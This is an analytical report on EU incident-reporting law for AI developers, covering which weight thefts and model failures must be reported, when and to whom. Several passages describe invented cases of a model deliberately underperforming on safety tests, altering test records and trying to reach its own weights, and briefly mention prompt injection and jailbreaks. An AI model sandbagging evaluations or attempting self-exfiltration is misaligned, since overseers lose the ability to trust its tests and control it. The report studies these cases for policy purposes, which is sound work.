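Larkfield must report a theft or dangerous model behavior to the authorities only if the event meets a definition in one of the laws. The definitions differ mainly in what must have gone wrong and whether harm must already have happened.

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an incident counts as serious if an AI system malfunctions, or is involved in some other incident, and this leads directly or indirectly to one of these harms:

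- a death, or serious damage to someone's health
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- a breach of EU-law duties meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An event is therefore reportable only if something went wrong with an AI system and led to a harm on the list. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), written for providers of high-risk systems, explains these conditions most fully. It interprets faults broadly to include a drop in accuracy, a short outage or unexpected behaviour. The link to the harm can be indirect, as when software misreads a scan and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis. But the draft covers only harm from intended uses and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which excludes accidents caused by a user's unexpected error.

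Most events fail the test because they do not cause a listed harm. The draft's examples of irreversible disruption include infrastructure that has to be rebuilt, records that cannot be restored and a substation that takes years to replace. A six-hour nationwide blackout might not qualify if every plant restarted undamaged, although a death during the blackout would qualify. Infringements of fundamental rights count only if they are significant and on a large scale, as when recruitment software excludes people because of their ethnicity. Property damage counts only if the property can no longer be used for its purpose.

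A stolen model, an attempted escape and the discovery of a dangerous capability are not on the list.

### From AI systems to models

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents, but Article 3(49) defines "serious incident" only for AI systems. The European Commission acknowledges this in its draft and refers model developers to the Code of Practice and to its guidelines on general-purpose models.

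Recital 115 partly closes the gap. As reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, it applies the duty when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Larkfield would therefore have to report a death caused by the flagship's output in another company's product. The word "development" suggests that harm done during training also counts. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) support this, since they date a model's lifecycle from the start of its large pre-training run. Neither text settles whether the duty covers a model that Larkfield never intends to release.

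Under Measure 9.3 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories report the harms on the Act's list and also any "serious cybersecurity breach", which expressly includes cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights. Exfiltration means that an unauthorised actor, or the model itself, accesses or transfers the weights or associated assets from their secure storage. Because access alone is enough, a signatory would have to report an intruder who opened the files but failed to send them out. A signatory must also report when it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the breach.

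The measure covers breaches to which the "involvement" of the model led. This awkward wording could seem to exclude thefts in which the model played no part, such as an engineer leaving with a copy on a drive. But the code's definition of exfiltration includes theft by outsiders, which would have little purpose if the measure covered only thefts that the model helped to carry out.

A more serious weakness is the code's rule that the AI Act's definitions prevail over any competing reading of a term. The Act defines "serious incident", and a theft without further harm does not meet that definition. A signatory could therefore argue that the code's extra category goes beyond its legal duty. But it would then be abandoning part of the code it relies on to show compliance, and the AI Office would probably notice. Meta and the leading Chinese developers have not signed the code, so the extra category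 does not bind them.

The theft of weights could fit into the Act's own list in two ways, but neither seems strong. The weights are valuable property, but the draft guidance describes harm to property as loss of use, and the owner still has a working copy. A theft might also reveal a breach of the duty to secure the model, in a law partly meant to protect fundamental rights. But the draft interprets the fundamental rights category narrowly, and a stolen file does not by itself interfere with anyone's rights on a large scale.

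### The draft guidance and the template

The draft guidance for high-risk systems and the template for models serve different purposes. According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the draft was released for public comment on 26 September 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. No final version appears to have been published by early December 2026, and the AI Omnibus has since made one much less urgent by postponing the high-risk rules.

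The draft explains in detail when an incident is serious, but it expressly leaves out the duty on models. Article 73(9) of the Act limits reporting to fundamental-rights cases for certain high-risk systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under another EU law. The draft applies this to AI in electricity, water and similar sectors because NIS2 covers those sectors. This leaves a gap, because NIS2 binds the grid operator, and the company that built the operator's AI software may have no NIS2 duties. If the final guidance keeps this approach, the company best able to explain why the software wrecked a substation might not have to report the incident. The limit does not apply to Article 55, so Larkfield's duty as a model developer would remain.

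The Commission published the template for models on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the template's fields follow the information that the Code of Practice requires. The law firm act legal lists them in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A developer gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's role, its own response and its recommendations to the authorities. It adds a root-cause analysis and any related patterns, such as near-miss data, as they become available.

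According to act legal, the Commission has made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and thinks developers need to record information continuously, because logs are easily lost before anyone recognises an incident. Recording this information in advance may be more useful than the form itself. act legal also regrets that the template has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

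The template's field on harm and victims suits an accident better than a theft. A developer whose weights had just been stolen would have to leave much of it blank. The template also doesn't help a developer decide whether to report. For that, the developer still depends on a definition written for AI systems and a voluntary code.

### Significant incidents under NIS2

NIS2 requires significant incidents to be reported. An incident is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of services provided through network and information systems, according to the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 7 Significant incidents with regard to cloud computing service providers* (2024). It is significant if it has caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to others.

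For cloud providers and several other digital businesses, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) turns the second part into a list of criteria, which its recitals call exhaustive. Meeting one criterion is enough. These are the main ones for a cloud provider, from the text on EUR-Lex:

| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Direct financial loss | Over €500,000 or 5 per cent of annual turnover, whichever is lower |
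| Trade secrets | Exfiltration of the company's own trade secrets |
| Harm to people | A death, or considerable damage to someone's health |
| Malicious access | Successful and unauthorised, and capable of causing severe operational disruption |
| Complete outage | More than 30 minutes |
| Limited availability | More than an hour for over 5 per cent of EU users or over 1 million, whichever is smaller |
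| Compromised service data, suspected malice | No minimum number of users |
| Compromised service data, any cause | Over 5 per cent of EU users or over 1 million, whichever is smaller |

The criteria on financial loss, trade secrets and harm to people also cover incidents that are merely "capable of causing" the result. Smaller incidents count as one if they occur at least twice in six months, have the same apparent cause and together pass the financial threshold.

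According to the recitals, a service has limited availability when it responds considerably more slowly than usual or loses a function such as chat. Larkfield might therefore have to report an incident in which its flagship model became very slow for 90 minutes on a busy afternoon, but it would have no such duty if the model deceived its testers.

Other digital businesses have slightly different thresholds. If Larkfield's chat service counted as an online search engine, Larkfield would have to report a complete outage of any length once it affected more than 5 per cent of EU users or more than 1 million of them. A data-centre provider must also report any compromise of physical access to its building. A company that rents space to Larkfield might therefore have to report an intruder near the servers that hold the weights, even if Larkfield had nothing to report.

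### Whether stolen weights are stolen trade secrets

If model weights are trade secrets, a cloud provider must report their theft under NIS2 even if the thief never uses them and no customer notices. ENISA's infographic *Implementing Regulation* lists the exfiltration of trade secrets as a separate reporting threshold, alongside financial loss and harm to people.

The regulation uses the definition of a trade secret in Directive 2016/943, which has three requirements. The information must be secret, meaning that people who work in the field do not generally know it or have ready access to it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. The person lawfully in control of it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

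The weights of Larkfield's flagship model seem to satisfy all three conditions. Customers see the model's answers but not its weights, competitors would pay a great deal for the weights, and Larkfield restricts access to them. The definition does not require a human to have written the information. The smaller model that Larkfield published does not qualify, since anyone can download it.

The requirement of reasonable steps could perversely excuse careless developers from reporting. If a developer left its weights on an unprotected server, they might not count as a trade secret, and it would then have no duty to report their theft under this criterion. In practice, few companies would argue this, because they would also give up their trade-secret claim against the thief.

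The criterion covers only trade secrets "of the relevant entity". Suppose Larkfield's Dublin subsidiary provides the API and is the company bound by NIS2. The copy of the flagship on the subsidiary's servers could count, since the Trade Secrets Directive defines a secret's holder as whoever lawfully controls it. The strongest model, which only the Californian parent holds, probably would not count.

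If one company both provides the API and holds all the weights, the criterion also covers the unreleased model, because it applies to any trade secret, whether or not the secret relates to the cloud service. This may be the most useful rule in binding EU law for reporting the theft of weights, since the AI Act's list omits theft and the Code of Practice is voluntary. But it applies only if Larkfield is a cloud provider or another digital business listed in the regulation. If Larkfield fell under NIS2 only as a research organisation, the detailed list would not apply, and a theft would be reportable only if it met the directive's general test of disruption, loss or damage.

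The financial loss test would probably be met anyway. According to the recitals, financial losses include forgone revenue and the cost of lawyers and forensic investigators, but exclude fines and later security improvements. Investigating the theft of a frontier model could easily cost more than €500,000. Theft of the flagship might also count as a malicious compromise of data related to the service. Larkfield would therefore have three grounds for reporting the loss of its public model, and disputing only one of them would make it difficult to justify not reporting.

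### Exploited flaws, bank failures and personal data

Since 11 September 2026, the CRA has required manufacturers to report two kinds of event. The first is an actively exploited vulnerability in their product, meaning one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Under the recitals, a flaw that a researcher finds in good faith is not reportable, however dangerous it is.

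If a hidden instruction on a web page made Larkfield's app send a user's files to a stranger, that would fit this trigger well. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, fits less easily. A user who talks the model into explaining how to make a toxin has exploited a weakness, but this endangers other people, not the security of the app or its users' systems.

The second trigger is a severe incident affecting the product's security. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, or if it could put malicious code into the product or a user's systems. An attack that tampered with the app's update channel would clearly meet this test.

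Under DORA, the bank must report major incidents, which are those with a high adverse impact on systems that support its critical or important functions. The detailed rules require such an incident to affect critical services and either involve successful malicious access that may lead to data losses or pass at least two other thresholds. These include affecting more than 10 per cent of the clients who use the service and costing more than €100,000. Halden might therefore have to report an outage at Larkfield that stopped the bank's loan scoring. The Commission's draft guidance says DORA also requires financial firms to report significant cyber threats, but Article 19 makes those reports voluntary.

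The GDPR requires a company to report a security breach that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to them. The exception is a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The theft of customer conversations would nearly always qualify for reporting. The theft of model weights qualifies only if they contain personal data that someone could realistically extract.

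### Four events

In the first of four invented cases, a Larkfield engineer with a valid login copies the flagship's weights and takes a job elsewhere. In the second, a researcher finds that the flagship recognises safety tests and deliberately performs badly on them, although it has caused no damage. In the third, a customer uses the flagship to break into a grid operator's control system and cuts the power for six hours. In the fourth, a model under test tries to reach the storage that holds its own weights, and a firewall stops it.

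The table shows what Larkfield must report if it is a cloud provider under NIS2 and has signed the Code of Practice.

| Rule | Engineer copies weights | Model misleads testers | Customer attacks grid | Blocked attempt in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(49) | No | No | Only with a listed harm, such as a death | No |
| Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes | No, but perhaps a Model Report update | Yes | No, but perhaps a Model Report update |
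| NIS2 | Yes | Probably not | No; the grid operator reports | No |
| CRA | Doubtful | No | No; the maker of an exploited product may have to | No |
| DORA | No | No | No; a bank may have to if its services fail | No |
| GDPR | Only if the weights contain personal data | No | No, unless personal data are affected | No |

The code's term "unauthorised actor" should cover the engineer. He was authorised to use the weights, but nobody authorised him to take them away, and the code lists disgruntled employees among its insider threats. It is unclear whether the theft must be reported under the CRA. The app's servers are part of the product, but the theft does not obviously make the app less secure for its users. If he had copied the weights from the training cluster instead, the CRA would not apply.

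The grid attack involves the most companies, and no single report will necessarily cover all of it. The operator knows that its control system failed but may not know that the attacker used an AI model, and Larkfield, which has the attacker's conversations with the model, may not connect them with a blackout. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* therefore requires signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media and incident databases. Larkfield could hardly call the attack unforeseeable, because large-scale hacking is one of the four risks that the code requires it to assess.

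Larkfield might not have to report the model that misleads its testers. NIS2 could apply if the model altered logs or test records, because that would compromise data integrity. The event would still have to meet one of the significance criteria, and most of the relevant ones require a suspected malicious act. It is an open question whether software can act maliciously when no person intends it to.

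The blocked attempt is a near miss under both NIS2 and the code. If the model had got a little further and reached the weights, this would have counted as exfiltration under the code, even if no copy left the company. If it had first taken over part of the company's network, Larkfield would have had an actual NIS2 incident, arguably one capable of causing the loss of a trade secret.

### Warnings without a breach or a harm

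Unlike the AI Act, the cyber laws can require a report before serious harm occurs. NIS2 requires one when a breach could cause serious loss, and its implementing regulation gives the example of an intruder who waits inside a network to cause disruption later. But something in the network, the data or the service must already have been compromised. Under the AI Act, any malfunction of an AI system can count, even without such a compromise, but nobody has to report it until it leads to a listed harm.

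A model that deceives its testers meets neither reporting test, because its servers still work and nobody has been hurt. Yet the discovery may be the earliest available sign of a loss of control. As the European Commission's draft notes, the OECD distinguishes AI incidents, which cause actual harm, from AI hazards, such as this one, which could cause it. The draft aims to align EU reporting with the OECD's work where possible, but the Act does not require anyone to report hazards.

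Weaker channels include voluntary reporting of near misses under NIS2 and the CRA, though those schemes concern cybersecurity and a report about a deceptive model would be unusual. Under the code, evidence that a model underperforms on purpose should also oblige a signatory to update its Model Report, because it casts doubt on the evaluations behind the company's case that the risks are acceptable. But the company makes that judgement itself, and a model still in testing may not yet have a Model Report.

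There are good reasons for a high threshold. The European Commission warns in its draft that without a filter, authorities would receive information that requires no action. Safety researchers also provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and a duty to report every result might discourage them from testing for it. A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. Developers could report only cases in which a model got past a safeguard meant to contain it, or in which they found that it had distorted the tests they relied on to release it. They would then not have to report blocked attempts, but the AI Office would still learn of a flagship model that had been failing its tests on purpose.

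## When each report is due

Larkfield has between 24 hours and 15 days to send its first report on a reportable event, depending on the law. The laws also differ on when that period starts, which often matters more than its length.

### The deadlines

Article 55 of the AI Act requires model developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (as quoted by act legal), but sets no specific deadline. Measure 9.3 of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives specific deadlines for models. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) gives the deadlines for products, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) gives those for financial firms under DORA.

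| Rule | First report | Fuller report | Interim reports | Final report | Time runs from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 (models) | "Without undue delay" | None | None | None | Not stated |
| Code of Practice (voluntary) | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights; 10 for a death; 15 for other listed harms | None | At least every four weeks until resolved | 60 days after resolution | Awareness of the model's involvement |
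| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 for other harms | Complete report, no set date | None | None | Awareness of the incident |
| NIS2 | 24 hours | 72 hours | On request | One month after the fuller report | Awareness of the significant incident |
| CRA, exploited flaw | 24 hours | 72 hours | On request | 14 days after a fix is available | Awareness of the exploitation |
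| CRA, severe incident | 24 hours | 72 hours | On request | One month after the fuller report | Awareness of the incident |
| DORA | 4 hours after classification as major, and at most 24 hours after awareness | 72 hours after the first report | When normal service returns | One month after the latest interim report | Classification and awareness |
| GDPR | None | 72 hours | Further details in stages | None | Awareness of the breach |

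A "widespread infringement" is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the AI Omnibus did not postpone it. But in practice nobody has to report under it yet, because it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk start to apply in December 2027 at the earliest.

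### What starts the clock

The deadline for a report usually runs from when a company is reasonably certain that an event has happened, not from the first security alert. Under the Commission's July 2026 guidance on the CRA, as the compliance site cyberresilienceact.eu summarises it, a manufacturer becomes aware of an event when an initial assessment gives it that degree of certainty. The recitals of the Commission's NIS2 rules for cloud providers use the same test, and so do the data protection authorities for the GDPR. This gives a company a few hours to rule out a false alarm, but it can't delay the assessment to gain time.

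Under the Code of Practice, the reporting period starts later, when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. Suppose a customer uses Larkfield's flagship model to cut a city's power on 1 February, and Larkfield reads about the blackout the next morning. If it finds the attacker's conversations in its logs on 26 April, it has until 28 April to report. The later start is reasonable because no developer could report every power cut in Europe. But it also gives more time to a company that looks less carefully. The main remedy is the code's separate requirement to search news reports and incident databases.

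*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to report a serious incident immediately after establishing that its system probably caused the harm, and in any event within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. A provider that learns of an injury and takes three weeks to trace it to its software could therefore be late. It might argue that a "serious incident" by definition involves an AI system, so it was not aware of one until it found the link. But Article 73 treats finding the link and becoming aware as separate moments, so the stricter reading, in which the 15 days start when the provider learns of the injury, seems better.

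The shortest deadline in the table is DORA's, which runs from the bank's own decision to classify an incident as major. Halden must report within four hours of that decision and within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident. But if Halden takes more than 24 hours to classify the incident, the 24-hour limit no longer applies, and it has four hours from classification. A bank that learns of an attack on Saturday and classifies it on Monday can therefore comply even though its supervisor hears two days later than intended. The regulation still requires the report "as early as possible", but that is harder to enforce than a fixed number of hours.

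Two of the final reports are due only after events that may take a long time to happen. The CRA's is due within 14 days of the release of a fix, so a flaw that nobody can fix has no final deadline. The code's is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. A theft of weights can be resolved even though nobody can take the weights back, because the code counts an incident as resolved once the developer has taken measures to repair the harm "if possible", and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. Larkfield largely decides when that is, but it must update the AI Office every four weeks until then, which gives it some reason to finish.

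### Hours, days and weekends

*Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (Council of the European Communities, 1971) contains the general rules for counting time in EU law. It mentions only acts of the Council and the Commission, because Parliament did not yet pass laws jointly with the Council in 1971, but regulators also apply it to later laws. NIS2 works through national laws, so a company should also check how its country counts time.

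The hour or day in which an event happens does not count. A company that becomes aware at 19:20 on a Friday starts counting hours at 20:00, and its 24 hours end at 20:00 on Saturday. Weekends and public holidays do count. A period in days that ends on one of them continues to the end of the next working day, but a period in hours is not extended. Any period of two days or more must include at least two working days.

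Under these rules, a two-day deadline can end later than a 72-hour one. Suppose that on the same Friday a provider learns that its high-risk system has wrecked a substation. The two-day deadline in Article 73 would fall on Sunday, move to Monday, and then move to the end of Tuesday so that the period includes two working days. A 72-hour deadline that started at the same moment would expire at 20:00 on Monday.

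The rule on two working days applies to "a period of two days or more", and it is unclear whether 72 hours counts as one. The weekend rule expressly excludes periods in hours but the rule on two working days does not, which suggests that 72 hours should also extend to Tuesday. The purpose of an emergency report suggests that it should not. Reporting by Monday evening is safe, and the extra day isn't worth a dispute with a regulator.

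The Code of Practice is not an EU act, so the 1971 regulation does not apply to it directly. The code uses "business days" for sending a safety framework to the AI Office but plain "days" for reporting incidents, so weekends probably count towards incident deadlines. A two-day report under the code would then be due on Sunday, two days before a two-day report under the AI Act.

Under DORA's own weekend rule, a financial firm whose deadline falls on a weekend or bank holiday can report by noon on the next working day. The rule does not apply to a bank's first two reports, so Halden would have to meet a Saturday deadline for those, while a small investment firm using the same API could probably wait until Monday.

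### A theft discovered on a Friday evening

At 14:05 on Friday 15 January 2027, an alarm goes off at Larkfield. By 19:20 the security team is reasonably certain of what happened. Intruders used a flaw in Larkfield's laptop app to take over an engineer's machine and then enter the company's network. They copied the flagship's weights from a server that runs the app and took some users' conversations, including questions from Halden's customers.

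In this example, Larkfield is a cloud provider under NIS2, has signed the Code of Practice and reports to the Irish authorities. It tells Halden about the incident at 10:15 on Saturday, and the bank classifies it as major at 14:30. All times are Irish.

| Latest time | Report | Sender | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sat 16 January, 19:00 | DORA first report | Halden | Austria's financial supervisor |
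| Sat 16 January, 20:00 | NIS2 early warning | Larkfield | Ireland's CSIRT |
| Sat 16 January, 20:00 | CRA early warnings, one for the flaw and one for the incident | Larkfield | Ireland's CSIRT and ENISA |
| Mon 18 January, 20:00 | NIS2 notification | Larkfield | Ireland's CSIRT |
| Mon 18 January, 20:00 | CRA notifications, flaw and incident | Larkfield | Ireland's CSIRT and ENISA |
| Mon 18 January, 20:00 | GDPR notification for Larkfield's own users | Larkfield | Ireland's data protection authority |
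| Tue 19 January, 11:00 | GDPR notification for the bank's customers | Halden | Austria's data protection authority |
| Tue 19 January, 19:00 | DORA intermediate report, if the first went in just before its deadline | Halden | Austria's financial supervisor |
| Wed 20 January, midnight | Code of Practice initial report | Larkfield | AI Office |
| Thu 4 February | CRA final report on the flaw, if the fix came out on 21 January | Larkfield | Ireland's CSIRT and ENISA |
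| Wed 17 February | Code of Practice update, four weeks after the initial report | Larkfield | AI Office |
| Thu 18 February | NIS2 final report and CRA final report on the incident | Larkfield | Ireland's CSIRT, and ENISA for the CRA |
| Fri 19 February | DORA final report | Halden | Austria's financial supervisor |
| Tue 11 May | Code of Practice final report, if Larkfield resolves the incident on 12 March | Larkfield | AI Office |

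The two companies file 17 reports, 13 of them from Larkfield. The CRA form requires a notification type, so Larkfield probably has to file separately for the flaw and for the incident. The total excludes notices to customers. Larkfield processes the conversations of Halden's customers on the bank's behalf, and Taylor Wessing points out that a processor must tell its client about every personal data breach, however minor.

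The GDPR requires a processor to give that notice "without undue delay" but doesn't set a deadline in hours. Halden's deadlines start when Halden learns of the breach, so if Larkfield had waited until Monday morning, the Austrian supervisor might not have heard until Monday afternoon, and the bank would not have missed a deadline. Banks can limit this delay by writing a number of hours into the contract.

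Larkfield should also record 19:20 in its own log, along with the name of whoever made the decision. For incidents, the CRA platform currently records when a company detected the event, which here would be 14:05, so Larkfield's early warning could look five hours late even though it was on time.

### Where the AI Act cuts double reporting

Two paragraphs of Article 73 of the AI Act are meant to keep companies from having to report the same event twice. Under paragraph 9, a provider that already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law only has to report breaches of fundamental rights. This applies to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and running a power grid. Paragraph 10 applies the same limit to AI that is a medical device or a safety component of one.

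The European Commission's draft guidance treats the reporting rules in NIS2, DORA and the directive on critical infrastructure operators as equivalent to the AI Act's in their sectors. One of its examples is software that decides whose electricity to cut in a shortage. The AI Act still requires a report if the software relies on a proxy for household income and keeps cutting off poor districts, but only the other laws require one if it blacks out the city by mistake. Their deadline is 24 hours rather than the AI Act's two days, so the authorities hear sooner. However, the report goes to a cybersecurity team, which may not ask what the software was supposed to do.

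The limits leave much of the overlap in place. The draft leaves overlap with the GDPR and the CRA to be addressed later. Makers of lifts and toys may still have to report the same accident under both the AI Act and their product rules. Machinery makers were in the same position until the AI Omnibus moved machinery out of that part of the Act. The Commission must now add matching duties to the machinery rules by August 2028.

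Neither paragraph applies to providers of models, because both cover only high-risk systems and Article 55 has no equivalent. Larkfield must still send the AI Office a full report on the January theft, even though it has already described the theft to the Irish CSIRT under two laws. The code reduces reporting only by letting a signatory combine several similar incidents in one report, due on the timetable for the first incident.

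Larkfield could benefit only if it also sold a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool based on the flagship. Under the AI Omnibus (European Union), incident reports on such a tool would go to the AI Office. Paragraph 9 would apply but paragraph 10 would not, since the office does not supervise AI in medical devices. Larkfield might then argue that its NIS2 duties as a cloud provider are "equivalent". That argument seems weak, because a hiring tool can reject every applicant over 50 without a network breach. Larkfield could also send the office two reports about one event, one as the model's provider and one as the tool's, with deadlines that start at different times. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) advises companies under both regimes to align their reporting processes where possible.

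### Whether the deadlines conflict

The deadlines for the January reports do not strictly conflict, because one timetable can satisfy them all. Every time limit in the laws is a maximum. The CRA, for example, requires the early warning "without undue delay and in any event within 24 hours" (text from Hannes Snellman's *Art. 14 CRA*). Nothing in these rules requires a company to wait before filing, so a company that meets the shortest deadline for every report also meets the others.

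A deadline comes closest to being impossible to meet when the CRA platform fails. ENISA tells companies to wait until the platform is back, but according to cyberresilienceact.eu, nothing in the CRA pauses the deadlines during an outage. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre accepts reports by email only when ENISA has officially declared the platform offline, and requires the formal filing afterwards (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*). If the platform froze at 19:30 on that Saturday and ENISA declared nothing until 21:00, Larkfield would have had no valid way to file on time. A regulator would be unlikely to punish Larkfield if it had phoned the CSIRT and kept a record.

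The platform also displays the wrong deadline for the 72-hour notification. It counts 48 hours from the early warning, so a company that files the warning promptly sees a deadline earlier than the legal one. If Larkfield files the warning at 22:00 on Friday, the platform shows the notification as due at 22:00 on Sunday, though the legal deadline is 20:00 on Monday. ENISA plans to correct this.

Larkfield has to send the CRA final report on the incident by 18 February, and after that it can no longer edit the platform's record. But its investigation may run until March, and the AI Office may not receive the full analysis until May. If the investigators find in March that the thieves had been inside the network since November, the CRA record will stay wrong unless Larkfield corrects it some other way. NIS2 handles this better because a company can send a progress report while an incident continues.

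Most of the deadlines fall close together. By Monday evening, Larkfield has made seven filings under three laws, in different forms, during the three days when its security team is trying to find out whether the intruders are still in its systems. Someone has to type the CRA reports into a browser by hand, and a colleague who takes over can't see a draft that another person saved.

The first filings are short. A CRA early warning needs little more than the type of event, the maker, the product, a title and, for an incident, whether the company suspects an attack. The deadlines for the longer reports are somewhat flexible. The GDPR allows a late notification if it explains the delay, according to a comparison table by GÉANT, the European research network. A bank that can't meet a DORA deadline must tell its supervisor before the deadline passes and give reasons. The code's deadlines apply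 "save in exceptional circumstances", and a signatory that lacks some of the required information can say so in its report.

A company that prepares the short forms in advance and assigns one person to file them could probably get through the first weekend without taking engineers off the response to the intrusion. A company with a small security team and no template would struggle, and the deadlines are the same for companies of every size.

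### Five days for stolen weights

In the January calendar, the developer's last deadline is for the AI Office. The warning to the Irish CSIRT is due by 20:00 on Saturday, and the report to the AI Office is due 100 hours later, by midnight at the end of Wednesday.

There is a case for giving companies longer to report to the AI Office. The Office has no emergency team and can't retrieve a stolen file, and the company has already notified the CSIRT, which can help with an intrusion. The initial report to the Office must also cover more than an early warning does, including the chain of events, the harm and the evidence of the model's role. A company that writes it on the first night will get much of it wrong.

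But the CSIRT knows about the theft only because the thieves used a flaw in a product and Larkfield counts as a cloud provider. If an engineer copies the weights from the training cluster of a company that NIS2 does not cover, neither law applies, and the report due on the fifth day under the code may be the first notice any authority receives. A developer that has not signed the code may not have to report the theft.

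The AI Office also has information that the CSIRT lacks. It holds the developer's report on the model, so it can tell whether the stolen model can find flaws in industrial control systems or only write good marketing copy. It is also in touch with the other leading developers, who may be vulnerable to the same attack that week. Whether the office would warn them quickly is untested, but it can't do so until it learns of the theft.

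The code's deadlines would also make more sense for early warning if theft had a shorter deadline than infrastructure disruption. Developers have two days to report serious disruption to infrastructure, which the operator and the public will usually have noticed, but five days to report a theft that only the developer and the thief may know about.

Five days is the outer limit, since the code repeats the AI Act's phrase "without undue delay". A developer that sent the Irish CSIRT a few lines on Saturday would struggle to explain why it waited until Wednesday to send them to the AI Office. But the office would have to argue that the developer was late despite meeting the five-day limit in a code the Commission has assessed as adequate, and a cautious legal department may well take the full five days.

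The CRA's two-step design would fix most of this. Signatories could send the AI Office a short alert within 24 hours of concluding that someone had taken the weights, and the full report by the fifth day. A developer covered by NIS2 or the CRA will already have written the alert. The office would receive some false alarms, but at most a few dozen companies train such models, so getting notice four days earlier seems worth it.

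## Where the reports go and who can read them

How useful the reports on the January theft are as a warning depends partly on what each recipient passes on, and to whom.

### From the first reader to the next

| Law | First reader | Who else must be told | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office; the developer also tells national AI authorities "as appropriate" | Nobody | Article 78 protects trade secrets and security interests but allows warnings |
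| NIS2 | National CSIRT, or an authority that forwards the report to it | Other affected countries and ENISA, "where appropriate" | Authorities must protect the company's security and commercial interests |
| CRA | National CSIRT and ENISA at the same time | CSIRTs wherever the product is available; the CSIRT's national market surveillance authority | The first CSIRT can delay sharing on security grounds |
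| DORA | Financial supervisor | The EU authority for that sector, national cyber authorities and, for banks, the European Central Bank and resolution authorities | Professional secrecy |
| GDPR | Data protection authority | Other data protection authorities concerned, in cross-border cases | Professional secrecy |

The Irish CSIRT must normally share Larkfield's CRA reports with its counterpart in every other EU country where Larkfield offers the app. The Austrian financial supervisor must pass the details of Halden's report to the European Banking Authority, the European Central Bank and Austria's cyber authorities. More than 30 public bodies could therefore have some account of the break-in by Sunday. None of these rules requires anyone to send one to the AI Office, which may hear nothing until Larkfield's own report arrives on Wednesday.

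Most of those bodies would not learn that the weights had been stolen. The CRA reports cover the app's security, and Halden describes the effect on the bank. The Irish CSIRT is the most likely to know, because Larkfield's grounds for reporting under NIS2 include the theft of a trade secret.

### Whether a CSIRT would tell the AI Office

NIS2 does not require the CSIRT to pass the report to the AI Office, and may discourage it from doing so. Under Article 2(13), authorities may exchange confidential business information with the Commission only where this is necessary to apply NIS2. The AI Office is part of the Commission, but it would want the report in order to apply the AI Act.

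A CSIRT that wants to share the report could argue that Article 64 of the AI Act supports doing so, because it requires member states to facilitate the AI Office's work. The Commission also attends the network of national CSIRTs as an observer, so its officials may hear of a large theft informally. The simplest solution is for the CSIRT to ask Larkfield for permission. A signatory of the Code of Practice has little reason to refuse, since it must report to the AI Office within days anyway.

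A developer that has not signed the code may believe that the AI Act does not require it to report a theft that has caused no further harm, and it may refuse to let the CSIRT tell the regulator responsible for the model. The regulator would then not know about the theft, even though the CSIRT did.

The AI Act has the same gap in the other direction. If an engineer copies weights from a company that NIS2 does not cover, the AI Office may be the only authority that receives a report. The Office can warn other authorities, but the Act does not require it to involve a CSIRT, which has the skills to help find out how the engineer took the files.

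DORA shows how lawmakers could close both gaps, because it names the bodies to which a supervisor must pass each report. A similar sentence in NIS2 could require CSIRTs to tell the AI Office when someone steals the weights of a model with systemic risk. The Commission is already proposing other changes to NIS2, so lawmakers could add this one at the same time.

### The CRA's platform

The CRA's single reporting platform, run by ENISA, is the only EU-wide portal for cyber incident reports that companies must already use. A manufacturer files once, through the section for the CSIRT of the country where it mainly makes its product security decisions. If it makes them outside the EU, as Larkfield probably does, other criteria determine the country, starting with where most of its EU staff work. For Larkfield, that is Ireland.

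The manufacturer can say how sensitive it considers the information, and the CSIRT can delay sharing it more widely for as long as security strictly requires. This matters most for flaws that nobody has fixed yet. If the CSIRT delays, it must tell ENISA why.

The platform has been open since 11 September 2026. Its known faults, such as showing the wrong deadline and not letting colleagues share drafts, slow filing somewhat but don't seem to stop reports from reaching their readers. A more basic limit is that the platform carries only reports about products, so a theft from the training cluster would normally not enter it.

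### The portal the Commission proposed

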